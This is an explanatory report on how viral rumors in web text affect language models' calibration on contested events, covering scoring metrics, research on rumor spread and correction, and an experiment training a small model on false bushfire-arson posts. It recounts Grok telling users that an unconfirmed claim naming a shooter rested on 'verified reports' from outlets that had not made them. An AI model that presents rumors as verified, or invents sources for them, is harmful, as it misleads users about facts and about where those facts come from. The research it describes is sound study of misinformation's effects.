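# How viral unverified claims in web text affect language model calibration on contested events

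## What does it mean for a model to be calibrated about an unconfirmed claim?

A language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Much of that text comes from the web, where many claims about a recent attack, election or epidemic were unconfirmed when they first appeared. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often the claims turn out to be true, so about 70 in 100 of the claims it rates as 70% likely are true. Researchers who study calibration on contested events ask whether this match holds for rumors, and whether training on widely repeated rumors damages it.

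In September 2025, Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, told users that an unconfirmed claim was based on verified reports. On September 10 a gunman shot and killed Charlie Kirk, an American conservative activist, at Utah Valley University. By late afternoon the next day, the authorities did not have the shooter in custody and had not released a name, according to PolitiFact's *Fact-checking false claims about shooter’s identity in Charlie Kirk shooting* (Abels, Tuquero and Briceño, 2025). But a post on X with more than 992,000 views named a man who had "allegedly" carried out the attack, and credited Fox News. When users asked Grok whether this was true, it replied that the man was the alleged suspect, "based on verified reports from CNN, NYT, and Fox News", according to NewsGuard's *After Kirk Assassination, AI ‘Fact Checks’ Spread False Claims* (2025). None of the three had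 reported it. The man, a 77-year-old retired banker, told The New York Times that he lived in Toronto and had been there at the time. CBS News found ten Grok posts that misidentified the suspect before officials released a name.

An assistant asked "who did it?" that evening could have asserted the rumor, as Grok did. It could also have denied the rumor, which would have been correct about the banker, but a flat denial before anyone has checked is as much a guess as the assertion. Chatbots made false denials too: on September 11 the X account of Perplexity, an AI search engine, posted that Kirk was "still alive", and Grok described authentic video of the shooting as satire. The assistant could instead have refused to discuss the matter, which avoids a false statement but leaves the user with only the viral post and withholds established facts, such as that police had detained two people and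 released both.

The model could instead have reported the state of the evidence: that the authorities had named nobody as of September 11, that a widely shared post named a man and credited Fox News, that Fox News had reported no such thing, and that the man himself said he was in Toronto. A reader can check each of these statements, and all of them remain true when police later name somebody else.

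### Rumors, false claims and contested events

A rumor is a claim in circulation that has not been confirmed. It may turn out true, turn out false or never be settled. Some research uses the word only for claims that proved false, but Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues (2016), in *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media*, reject that usage and keep the older definition, "unverified and instrumentally relevant information statements in circulation". Their collection of 330 Twitter conversations includes both rumors that proved true and rumors that proved false. Two examples from November 2014 were both unconfirmed when they spread. One was that a museum in Bern would accept a collection of modernist art from the son of a Nazi-era dealer, which it later did. The other was that the singer Prince would play a secret concert in Toronto. People queued outside the venue, but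 the concert never took place.

A false claim, by contrast, is one that the evidence contradicts. The distinction matters for judging a model's answer, because "that is false" is the right reply to a false claim but not to a rumor nobody has yet checked. It also matters for interpreting experiments, because a researcher who trains a model on invented falsehoods knows the right answer in advance, unlike people who read a rumor in its first hours.

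A contested event is one whose facts are not yet established, cannot be established, or are established but still widely disputed. A model should answer differently in each situation, and the Kirk case includes an example of all three.

On September 11, 2025, the identity of Charlie Kirk's shooter was not yet settled. A good answer to such a question includes a date, because the evidence is about to change. *Charlie Kirk's assassination, one year later* (Putterman, 2026) reports that prosecutors have since charged Tyler James Robinson with the murder, and that on September 1, 2026 a judge found enough evidence for a trial. Robinson has pleaded not guilty and no court has reached a verdict, so an accurate answer now names him as the accused without saying he is guilty.

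Other questions are never settled. Zubiaga and colleagues followed nine events, and even after a consensus had formed about them, the journalists on the team had a third label, "unverified", for stories that were neither confirmed nor disproved. In the Kirk case, federal tests matched the spent casing to the recovered rifle but could not conclusively match a bullet fragment to it. Experts told PolitiFact that such a result usually means the fragment was too deformed or carried too few marks. If no better test comes along, ballistics will never settle that point, so a model should give a stable answer instead of waiting for news. It should say that the test was inconclusive, explain why, and add that an inconclusive test does not rule the rifle out.

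The cause of Kirk's death is settled but disputed. Utah's medical examiner certified a gunshot wound to the neck, while a popular conspiracy theory holds that a hidden microphone exploded. An assistant should state the medical finding as fact and may add that some people reject it. More caution does not always improve calibration, and hedging here would be an error. CBS News found that Grok also made this error, describing reports of Kirk's death as conflicting after officials had confirmed it.

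### How a claim reaches a model

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. At each point in a huge corpus of text, the model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment (a "token") that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It does this whether or not the passage's claim is true. "It's not based on fact checking", S. Shyam Sundar, who directs a center for responsible AI at Penn State University, told CBS News. The people who assemble the corpus choose which pages to include and whether to keep each page's provenance, such as its web address, author or date.

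Continued pretraining means training an already trained model on new text, using the same next-word prediction as before. Companies use it to add recent or specialized material. Researchers use it for experiments because training a large model from scratch for each test would cost too much. They add a known amount, called the dose, of text containing a false claim. They then compare the resulting model with a matched control, which is trained in the same way on the same amount of text, but with a true or neutral claim in place of the false one.

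Instruction tuning comes after pretraining and turns the text predictor into an assistant. The model trains on example requests with suitable answers, and often on ratings of its own answers. It learns the habits of an assistant, including when to decline and how to hedge. Some researchers also add rewards for well-calibrated confidence at this stage. The examples are far fewer than the pages in pretraining, so most news events will not appear among them.

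Retrieval does not change a model's weights. The system runs a search and gives the model the results along with the user's question, and the model answers from that text and from what it learned in training. Grok's error about the banker almost certainly came from the retrieved text or from the question itself. Nobody had linked the man to the shooting before September 10, so a model trained earlier could not have learned the link. Every user who asked about the rumor included it in the question. The Kirk case therefore illustrates the failure but is not evidence about training. Separate tests are needed to find out whether the same posts cause the same failure once they are part of a training corpus.

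### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Strictly speaking, nobody can be calibrated about one claim. If a model puts a rumor at 70% and the rumor proves false, the 70% may still have been the best available estimate. Calibration is a property of many claims taken together, and the usual measure of it is expected calibration error (ECE). *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) gives the common version, which sorts N predictions into ten bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its claims that were right:

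ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of zero. ECE is calculated the same way whether the claim is that a rumor is true or, as in most studies, that the model's own answer to a quiz question is correct.

The Brier score works claim by claim. It comes from weather forecasting, where Brier introduced it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). For a stated probability pᵢ and an outcome yᵢ, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false:

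Brier score = (1 / N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better. (Some authors sum over every possible answer, which doubles the score for a true-or-false claim, so numbers from different papers need care.)

Suppose 70 of 100 rumors prove true. This share is invented for the example, and real collections of rumors give other figures. Each answer's score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false), so lower is better. A model that always answers "100%" scores 0 on each of the 70 true rumors and 1 on each of the 30 false ones, for an average of 0.30. A model that always answers "70%" scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 on each true rumor and 0.7² = 0.49 on each false one, for an average of (70 × 0.09 + 30 × 0.49) / 100 = 0.21. Always answering "50%" scores 0.25 on every rumor, which is better than always answering "100%" but worse than answering with the actual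 share of true rumors.

The 70% answer is perfectly calibrated. It is also nearly useless to somebody who wants to know about one rumor in particular, because it gives the same number to the true ones and the false ones. What it lacks is discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to claims that are true. The Brier score contains both properties, and a short derivation in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) separates them. Suppose a model gives probability p to a group of claims of which a share q is true. Its expected score on the group is

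q(p − 1)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is zero only if p equals q, so the way to get the lowest expected score is to report the real share. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. Averaging over all groups, with wₖ for the fraction of claims in group k and ȳ for the overall share of true claims, gives

Brier score = Σₖ wₖ(pₖ − qₖ)² − Σₖ wₖ(qₖ − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

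The first sum measures miscalibration and is also called reliability. The second measures discrimination, or resolution, and lowers the score. The remaining term is the uncertainty in the claims themselves, which no forecaster can change. For the 100 rumors, it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

Suppose 50 of the 100 rumors have better sources than the rest, and 45 of those 50 prove true, against 25 of the other 50. A model that answers "90%" for the first group and "50%" for the second is calibrated, and its answers also help the user see which rumors are more likely to be true. Another model gives 60% to every true rumor and 40% to every false one, so it separates them perfectly but is poorly calibrated. The last column of the table gives AUROC, a common measure of discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting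 as half.

| Way of answering | ECE | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 100% | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Always 50% | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Always 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 90% if well sourced, otherwise 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| 60% if true, 40% if false | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 1.00 |

Of the five models in the table, the timid one has the best Brier score but the worst expected calibration error (ECE). Ranking the models by ECE alone would hide the fact that a user who learned to read the timid model's "60%" as "true" would never misjudge a claim.

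In practice, calibration error can fall while predictions get worse. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, reexamined a method of adjusting image classifiers' confidence that had looked best on calibration error. On one standard image collection, the method cut miscalibration to about a seventh of its former level but more than doubled the Brier score and lowered accuracy from 95.1% to 89.0%. On a harder collection, accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3%.

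Language models show a similar pattern. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested small open Qwen2.5 models on 842 questions, of which they got about 28% right. Confidence expressed in words, once converted to probabilities and calibrated, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037. Agreement among ten repeated answers had a higher ECE, 0.070, but twice the discrimination and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). The verbal signal's calibration error was low because its values stayed close to the average, much like those of the model that always answers "70%".

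All of these measures need an outcome. Once a rumor resolves, an evaluator can score the earlier answer against what happened. If a question never resolves, there is no outcome to score against, so the evaluator has to judge whether the answer's wording described the evidence accurately.

### Probabilities, stated figures and wording

A model's confidence in a claim can be measured by the probability it assigns internally to an answer, the figure it gives when asked ("I am 80% sure"), or the words it uses ("reportedly", "it is confirmed"). On current evidence, these do not all measure the same thing.

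Internal probability is the measure closest to what training changes. A direct probe estimates it by asking the model for the fact itself or by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the true and false answers. But this is the probability of a string of words in a context, and it depends heavily on that context. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each model's answer fixed and changed only the text before it, using five open models and four sets of questions. The answers had an average probability of 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. The ranking of the answers also changed, so simple rescaling would not correct the difference. A single probability therefore can't be taken as the model's "real" confidence in a rumor. Comparing a trained model with a matched control in the same context avoids part of this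 problem.

When a model states its confidence as a number, that number is generated text like the rest of its reply. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model learns from its corpus how people express confidence, which differs from how often they are right. The stated figures tend to be high. In tests by Ghosh and colleagues, 13,121 of 15,000 replies gave a confidence of 90 or more out of 100. The same models could also choose to answer or pass, with one point for a right answer, a loss of two for a wrong one and zero for a pass. Under that scoring, passing makes sense only when confidence is below two thirds. Yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions where they had stated 90 or more. They had at most 7 billion parameters, far fewer than commercial assistants, so the exact rates will not carry over to those assistants.

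Most users see a model's confidence only in its wording, since few people ask an assistant for a percentage. Wording is also the hardest form of confidence to score, because readers disagree about what hedges mean. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) notes that "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably stand for 30% or for 70%. A model might still use its hedges consistently, so that a reader could learn what it means by each one. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, against this looser standard. They estimated a model's internal confidence from agreement among its repeated answers, averaged it over the sentences containing each hedge, and checked how well that average predicted internal confidence elsewhere. For GPT-5, the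 typical error was 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and 0.26 on other datasets. Models did seem to rank their hedges in a steady order across datasets, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When unhedged sentences were excluded, the rank correlation for one model, Qwen3-32B, dropped from 0.88 to 0.27.

Models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering have the same problem. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) scored each reasoning step for how decisive its wording was (D) and how confident the model was internally (C), and defined faithfulness as 1 − |D − C|. QwQ-32B correctly answered 11% of a set of very hard expert questions. Its wording averaged 0.55 for decisiveness, and its internal confidence was 0.61, 0.70 or 0.82, depending on the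 estimate used.

Faithfulness in this sense is different from calibration, and the difference matters for rumors. Suppose a model has thoroughly absorbed a false rumor. It assigns the rumor a high internal probability, gives 95% when asked, and writes "it is confirmed". All three signals agree, so the model is perfectly faithful, but it is wrong. Training it to word its answers in line with its internal confidence would not correct the error. None of the experiments above tested this case. They used trivia, science, law and mathematics questions with known answers, so they show how loosely the signals match in general, but not how they behave when the claim is a rumor.

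For rumors, a cruder measure is often the most practical. The assertion rate is the share of a model's answers that state a given unconfirmed or false claim as fact. Counting hedging words is not enough to measure it. Grok's reply about the banker contained the word "alleged", just as the viral post had contained "allegedly". But a sensible grader would count the reply as an assertion, because it cited three news outlets where the post had cited one, and it called their reports verified.

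## How do rumors spread, and when do corrections arrive?

A model can learn about a rumor only from what people wrote about it: posts, replies, news articles, corrections and fact-checks. In the first hours, most of this text supports the rumor, and people write roughly as confidently about false rumors as about true ones. Corrections usually come later, and many rumors never get one. It is less clear how much this skews a model's training text, because rumor researchers mostly count shares rather than the documents a model learns from.

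### The first hours

Zubiaga and colleagues collected rumors from Twitter in 2014 and 2015, while the events were still unfolding. They followed five major news events: the protests in Ferguson, the shooting on Parliament Hill in Ottawa, the siege of a Sydney café, the attack on the newspaper Charlie Hebdo and the Germanwings plane crash. They also followed single stories, such as a rumored Prince concert. They kept tweets that many people had retweeted. Once the facts were clear, journalists on the team marked which of these tweets had been rumors, how each story ended and, where they could find it, which tweet settled the matter. Crowd workers then labeled 4,842 tweets in 330 conversations for whether each one supported the rumor, how certain it sounded and what evidence it offered.

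| | Proved true | Proved false | Never settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 159 | 68 | 103 |
| Median time until a tweet settled the rumor | about 2 hours | over 14 hours | – |
| Share of posts that sounded certain before that tweet (median) | 0.575 | 0.618 | 0.571 |
| Share of posts that sounded certain after it (median) | 0.563 | 0.556 | – |

False rumors take several times as long to settle as true ones, which gives them more time to gather supporting posts. The paper's explanation is that disproving a claim is harder than confirming it. The delays in the table come from the 129 conversations for which the journalists found a tweet that settled the rumor. They knew the outcome of 98 others but found no such tweet, in some cases perhaps because the answer came weeks later, so the typical delay may be longer than the table shows.

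The certainty figures matter most for calibration. People did not write more confidently about true rumors. If they had, a model could have learned to treat confident wording as a sign of truth. Suppose a reader thinks a rumor is as likely to be true as false, and treats the medians in the table as the chance that any one post sounds certain. After reading a post that sounds certain, the reader should put the chance that the rumor is true at 0.575 / (0.575 + 0.618) = 48%. After a hedged post, the figure is 0.425 / (0.425 + 0.382) = 53%. Either kind of post barely changes the reader's estimate, and the confident one slightly lowers it. Crowd workers found certainty hard to judge (each worker's label matched the majority's only 61% of the time), and that kind of noise can hide a modest difference, but nothing in the data suggests that true rumors sound more certain.

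The presence of evidence was also a poor sign that a rumor was true. Before a tweet settled whether a rumor was true, a median of 89% of the posts about false rumors offered some kind of evidence, compared with 85% for true rumors. The researchers defined evidence broadly, counting links, pictures, quotations and arguments. Accounts whose followers far outnumbered the accounts they followed were mostly news organizations, and they tended to support rumors whether these later proved true or false. They also wrote with certainty and cited somebody else's report. The accounts that denied rumors tended to have fewer followers.

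Early posts supporting an unsettled rumor got by far the most retweets. Retweets of posts from this early stage typically surged in the first minutes and faded in less than 20. Denials got the fewest retweets, whether or not the rumor was true. No tweet that started a conversation denied a false rumor before it was settled. In the Charlie Hebdo case, 96% of the retweets of rumor tweets spread claims that were still unverified, 4% spread wrong claims and none spread accurate ones. People began to deny false rumors in large numbers once a tweet had settled them, and this was the only situation in which denials outnumbered support.

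The ratio of posts supporting a rumor to posts denying it varies widely between events. Zubiaga and colleagues cite earlier counts by Starbird and colleagues, who found 44, 18 and 5 supporting posts per denial for three false rumors about the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. Another team found about one denial for every post supporting a false rumor after the 2010 earthquake in Chile.

### Do false claims spread further than true ones?

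*The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) is the best-known comparison of how true and false claims spread. It covers about 126,000 cascades on Twitter from 2006 to 2017. A cascade is one independent post of a claim and all its retweets, so one rumor can have many cascades. Six fact-checking organizations had judged the claims. Falsehoods were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true claims, even after controlling for the original poster's followers, activity and account age. True claims took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. The largest 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000 people, while true ones rarely reached more than 1,000.

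The researchers suggest that false rumors spread more widely than true ones because they are more novel. They compared rumors with the tweets that about 5,000 users had seen in the previous 60 days, and false rumors differed more from those tweets than true ones did. This comparison cannot show that novelty causes retweets, as the researchers acknowledge. Bots and famous accounts don't explain the difference in spread. It remained after the researchers removed automated accounts, and the people who spread falsehoods had fewer followers than those who spread true claims.

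The sample limits how far these results generalize. The authors found cascades by looking for replies that linked to a fact-checking site, so a true claim could enter the data only if somebody had doubted it enough to check it. This leaves out most ordinary news. The data also exclude claims that nobody could settle. Three students judged another 13,240 cascades that no fact-checker had covered, and the results were nearly identical. This answers the concern that fact-checkers pick unusual falsehoods, but it doesn't make up for the missing unsettled claims.

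That worry was reasonable, since fact-checkers do not choose rumors at random. Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024), in *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*, examined 135 false, misleading or unsubstantiated rumors about the 2022 US midterm elections, regardless of whether anyone had fact-checked them. Fact-checkers had covered 63 of them, or 47%, including all nine rumors about statistically improbable results but only 6 of the 32 about people being kept from voting. The rumors they covered also had more posts, with a median of 9,613 against 1,687 for the rest.

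Juul and Ugander (2021) reanalyzed the 2018 data in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, controlling for cascade size because size alone tends to make cascades deeper and broader. The structural differences between true and false cascades almost entirely disappeared. This suggests that false claims spread in much the same way as true ones but are more infectious, meaning that each person who sees one is more likely to pass it on. The reanalysis does not challenge the finding that false cascades were larger. Some differences at the level of single retweets may also remain after controlling for size. In a retweet-level analysis in *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media* (2022), false rumors still drew more onward retweets, though their advantage shrank as a cascade aged.

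Depth is the least certain of these measures. Twitter credits every retweet to the original poster, so researchers must infer who passed a post to whom, and according to *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024), the potential for error grows with cascade size. Retweet counts avoid this problem, but studies using them disagree. In the tweets Zubiaga and colleagues collected, early posts supporting true rumors got more retweets than early posts supporting false ones. Those tweets came from a few breaking events and had already passed a popularity threshold, which may explain the disagreement. "False news travels faster" is a fair summary for claims that fact-checkers examine, but it is less reliable for the first hours of a news event.

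Seeing a rumor repeatedly also seems to make people more likely to share it. *Beyond the "Truth"* (Casanova and Alvarez, 2026) examines nearly 15 million posts on Truth Social, a platform with mostly conservative users, around the 2024 US election. Users became more likely to share a false election claim each additional time they saw it. The data are observational, so part of this pattern could arise because users who follow many rumor-spreading accounts are already more inclined to share rumors. Just under 100,000 of the posts, or about 0.7%, repeated one of the false claims on a US government list. The count excludes jokes and vague allusions, so the full share was probably higher, but even on this platform such posts were a small part of the total.

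### How long a correction takes

An effective correction can arrive long after the first one, as happened with a rumor that spread after the earthquake that hit Japan on March 11, 2011. Takayasu, Sato and colleagues (2015), in *Rumor Diffusion and Convergence during the 3.11 Earthquake*, examined all tweets in Japanese from the following week. Gas tanks on Tokyo Bay had exploded, and at about 18:00 people began to warn each other that harmful chemicals might fall with the rain. The first tweet to call this scientifically false appeared 90 minutes later and had little effect. Rumor tweets grew much faster than corrections that evening, and the two were about equal in number only by early the next afternoon. Corrections surged at about 15:00, 21 hours after the rumor began, when the city hall of Urayasu, near the tanks, denied the rumor on its website and to its roughly 15,000 Twitter followers.

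After that the correction overtook the rumor, which soon disappeared. The study counted 88,657 users, of whom 56,818 posted the correction and 38,226 posted the rumor, so only about 6,400 did both. Five in six of the people who spread the rumor never posted the correction. Corrections can therefore outnumber rumor posts, at least when an official body with the relevant facts speaks clearly, but they mostly come from people who didn't spread the rumor, and they leave the original posts as they were.

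Professional fact-checks usually take longer. Wack and colleagues found that, for the 2022 election rumors that fact-checkers covered, the median fact-check came four days after the rumor first appeared. On average, 79% of the posts about a rumor came before the fact-check. Fact-checks made up less than 1.2% of the conversation about these rumors, and people shared the fact-checks almost entirely within their own political camp. Wack and colleagues counted only articles that were labeled as fact-checks, came from sources rated unbiased and credible, and appeared in a Google search. They did not count ordinary news reports that corrected a rumor, so the real amount of corrective text was larger.

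### Crowd-written notes

Since 2021, X has had a faster alternative called Community Notes. Volunteers write a short note about a post, and other volunteers rate it. X shows the note to the public only if enough raters find it helpful, including raters who usually disagree with each other. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since adopted or tested similar systems.

Community Notes appear sooner than most professional fact-checks, but slowly compared with how fast posts spread. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) analyzed about 1.8 million notes. Among posts that got a helpful note, the median wait was 15.3 hours, and the mean was 65.7 hours because some notes took many days. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) cites a similar median of 18.1 hours and compares it with the 6.25 hours in which an average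 post collects half of its reposts. By then, X has attached only 13.5% of the notes that raters will eventually find helpful, according to the research review *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025).

Most Community Notes never appear publicly. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) covers 437,396 notes from November 2022 to July 2024. X displayed 10.0% of them and later withdrew 30.2% of those as more ratings came in, leaving about 7% of all notes visible.

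The wait for a note includes the time to write it and the time to rate it. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) gives a median of 10.4 hours until somebody writes a note and 7.2 more until raters reach a verdict. *Better with Experience* (2026), also about health, puts each stage at roughly six to seven hours. AI can shorten the writing stage, and X has let AI programs submit notes since July 2025 (*Needs More Ratings*, 2026), but people still have to rate the notes, so faster writing doesn't shorten the rating stage. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) found that notes cut reposts more when they arrived sooner, although posts that get notes quickly may differ in other ways from posts that get them slowly.

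Informal denials arrive much earlier. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (Zhang et al., 2025) examined replies to posts that later received a public note. Of these posts, 99.3% drew a fact-checking reply within two hours, and the median first reply came after six minutes. This is compatible with the scarcity of early denials in the 2014 and 2015 rumors, because a reply under a viral post is different from a denial that people share. The replies are also a poor sign of falsehood for a model that reads them, since 79% of posts that never had a note or a request for one drew a fact-checking reply just as quickly.

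A claim may appear in many posts besides the one a note is attached to. Arora and colleagues took 340 claims that had received helpful notes on X in a single week of May 2026 and searched Bluesky, a competing network, for posts making the same claims. They found 916 posts, covering 140 of the claims. Almost half of the posts (47.8%) appeared after X already had a helpful note on the claim.

### Corrections rarely say that a claim is true

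Volunteers can write notes saying that a post on X is accurate, but under its rules X never displays them. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check? True!*, studied 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to verify in January and February 2026. Volunteers wrote 2,981 such notes on some of these posts. Professional fact-checkers also seldom confirm claims. In a collection of about 118,000 claims checked by 39 organizations, only 8% of the verdicts were "true". By contrast, Grok judged 51.4% of the posts true where it gave a true-or-false verdict. Grok makes mistakes, but a second AI system agreed with about four in five of its "true" verdicts and a similar share of its "false" ones.

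Fact-checks are a biased sample of how rumors turn out, so a model that learned from them alone could conclude that a claim people are questioning is almost always false. When a rumor is confirmed, the confirmation usually appears in an ordinary news story that states the fact without mentioning that it was once a rumor. For example, the first reports in October 2014 that a New York doctor had Ebola relied on unnamed sources. The claim proved true, and reporters had no reason to label it a confirmed rumor in later stories.

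AI systems now add to this record, since each public answer from Grok is a newly worded text about the claim. Wack and Warren report that the median Grok answer appeared 59 seconds after the question, while the median public note came 7.3 hours after the first question about the post. Only 3.3% of the posts had a public note at the time of data collection, and there were about thirty Grok answers for every post with a note. Grok's answers can be wrong, as the case of the retired banker in Toronto shows, and only 30.4% of them named a source or gave a link.

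### How news sites repeat a rumor

News articles may matter more than tweets for training because they are longer, stay online and state the claim in full sentences. Silverman (2015) followed more than 100 online rumors through over 1,500 news articles between August and December 2014 in *Lies, Damn Lies, and Viral Content*, a Columbia Journalism Review report. Many sites did little or no checking. They linked to another outlet's story, which often linked to a further one, and the chain typically ended at a social media post or a thinly sourced claim. A reader who saw the same story on a dozen sites could easily think each site had confirmed it independently.

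Many outlets ran headlines that declared a rumor true above articles that called it unverified. Others hedged with "reportedly" or phrased the claim as a question, but outlets had no consistent practice for what these signals meant. Few followed up on the story, since traffic peaks when a rumor is new and they had little reason to report how it ended. Outlets with stricter standards tended to say nothing about a rumor rather than debunk it.

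That autumn, a fake news site falsely claimed that a whole Texas town was under quarantine for Ebola, and the story collected over 130,000 likes and shares on Facebook. Silverman found five articles debunking it, which together got about a third as many. The study shows how one unconfirmed post can become many differently worded articles with no new evidence. It is more than a decade old and covers stories chosen because they were circulating as rumors, so it cannot show how often news sites do this today.

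### From shares to training text

None of these counts directly measures how often a rumor appears in a model's training data. A retweet passes on existing text without creating a new document. Developers also often remove duplicates from training data, so a post that a million people shared may appear once or not at all. Reworded posts and news articles that retell the story are more likely to remain.

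Counting separate texts instead of retweets can change whether true or false claims look more common. False claims in the Vosoughi data drew more retweets, but true rumors were more likely to have over 1,000 cascades, each of which starts with an independent post. In the Japanese earthquake case, counting separate texts favors the rumor. The city hall's correction got 21,204 retweets, while the most popular tweet of the rumor got 2,078. If a data builder keeps one copy of each, the correction loses that tenfold lead. The rumor had also come from several users at almost the same moment, which makes it more likely to survive in more than one wording.

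Posts also disappear before anyone collects them. Wack and Warren report that by August 2026, 11.5% of the posts people had asked Grok about in January and February were no longer available. Takayasu and colleagues could not identify who started the chemical rain rumor because some users had already deleted their tweets. A corpus gathered months later may therefore contain less of a rumor than people saw at the time, especially if embarrassed users deleted their posts.

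Corrections vary in how much sense they make on their own. A Community Note has at most 280 characters and often makes sense only beside the post it corrects, as Arora and colleagues point out. If a training corpus includes the post without the note, the claim appears uncorrected. If only the note is included, it may be unclear what the note is denying. A professional fact-check repeats the claim, gives the evidence and states a conclusion, so it makes sense even if a crawler saves nothing else. That doesn't mean it will undo the rumor's effect on a model or a human reader.

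The size of the imbalance between rumors and corrections depends heavily on how they are counted. For the 2022 election rumors, Wack and colleagues had over 1.8 million posts and 164 fact-check articles, or about 11,000 posts per article. But many posts in a viral conversation are retweets or near-copies of a few lines, while each article is a full page. The imbalance could be far smaller after duplicates are removed from the training data, though 72 of the rumors would still have no fact-check.

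## Does a model trained on false social media posts repeat them as fact?

A model trained on false social media posts can repeat them as fact, at least when the posts make up a noticeable share of the text it has just trained on. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained a small language model on Facebook posts that made a misleading claim about bushfires in Australia. The trained models stated the claim as fact in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 1 of 36 after the same amount of training on neutral text. The evidence for rumors in general is weaker, because this experiment covers a single claim and the other experiments that trained models on social media posts or news measured something else.

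Tian and Rizoiu trained their models on the false claim and then asked them ordinary questions about the fires, much as users would question an assistant trained on a viral rumor. They did not plant a trigger, as many studies of poisoned training data do. A trigger is a special phrase that sets off the bad behavior when it appears in a later prompt.

### A police statement and its retelling

On January 6, 2020, during a severe fire season, police in New South Wales reported that they had taken legal action against 183 people over 205 offences since November 8. The 183 included people who received only a caution. Police had charged 24 people over fires that they alleged were deliberately lit.

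Facebook posts that month instead claimed that 183 arsonists had been arrested in New South Wales alone, or that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The number 183 was real, but it counted everyone who faced legal action, not only those accused of lighting fires. The posts also described charges and cautions as arrests for arson, and called people arsonists who had at most been accused. Because the police figures were already public, the claim counts here as false rather than as an unsettled rumor. It was part of a wider claim, popular on social media that season, that arsonists were to blame for the fires.

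### How the experiment worked

Tian and Rizoiu continued pretraining Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 256,000 tokens of text. (The paper's main text calls the model Qwen3.5, but the appendices consistently give Qwen2.5-1.5B.) They prepared three versions of this text. The false version contained 100 passages from the misleading posts, the corrected version replaced these with accurate rewrites, and the neutral version replaced them with background text. The false passages averaged about 45 tokens each and totaled 4,500 tokens, or 1.76% of the text.

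All three versions also included accurate passages about other kinds of police enforcement, which gave 183 as the number of people facing legal action. A model could therefore mention 183 without having seen any false posts.

The researchers trained each version with three random seeds, producing nine models. They gave every model the same 12 prompts, which asked for summaries, interpretations, opinions and public briefings about the fires. No prompt supplied the false claim, and ten didn't mention arson or deliberate lighting. Two annotators, who did not know which text a model had trained on, marked whether each answer affirmed that people had been arrested for arson. They did not count denials, or quotations that the answer did not endorse. The annotators agreed on every answer.

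| Training text | Answers stating arson arrests | Briefings stating arson arrests | Answers giving a wrong number for deliberately lit fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| False posts | 15 of 36 | 7 of 9 | 17 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 | 0 of 9 | 18 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 | 0 of 9 | 2 of 36 |

The assertion rate, shown in the first column, was 42% after training on false posts, 8% after corrected posts and 3% after neutral text. The original model never made the claim. Of the 15 assertions, 13 were in response to prompts that did not mention arson, so users would not have needed to ask a leading question to get the claim. Asked for a short news brief about the police update, one model wrote that "13 people were arrested for arson during the current fire season". It presented the claim, without hedging, as something the police had reported.

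The 36 answers in each row come from only three trained models, so they are not independent. The models trained on false posts made the claim in 5, 2 and 8 of their 12 answers, while no model in the other two groups made it more than once. If the training text made no difference, each version would be equally likely to produce the most assertions within a seed, and the false posts would do so in all three seeds about once in 27 tries. This is reasonable evidence that the posts caused the assertions, but much weaker evidence about the rate, which varied fourfold between seeds.

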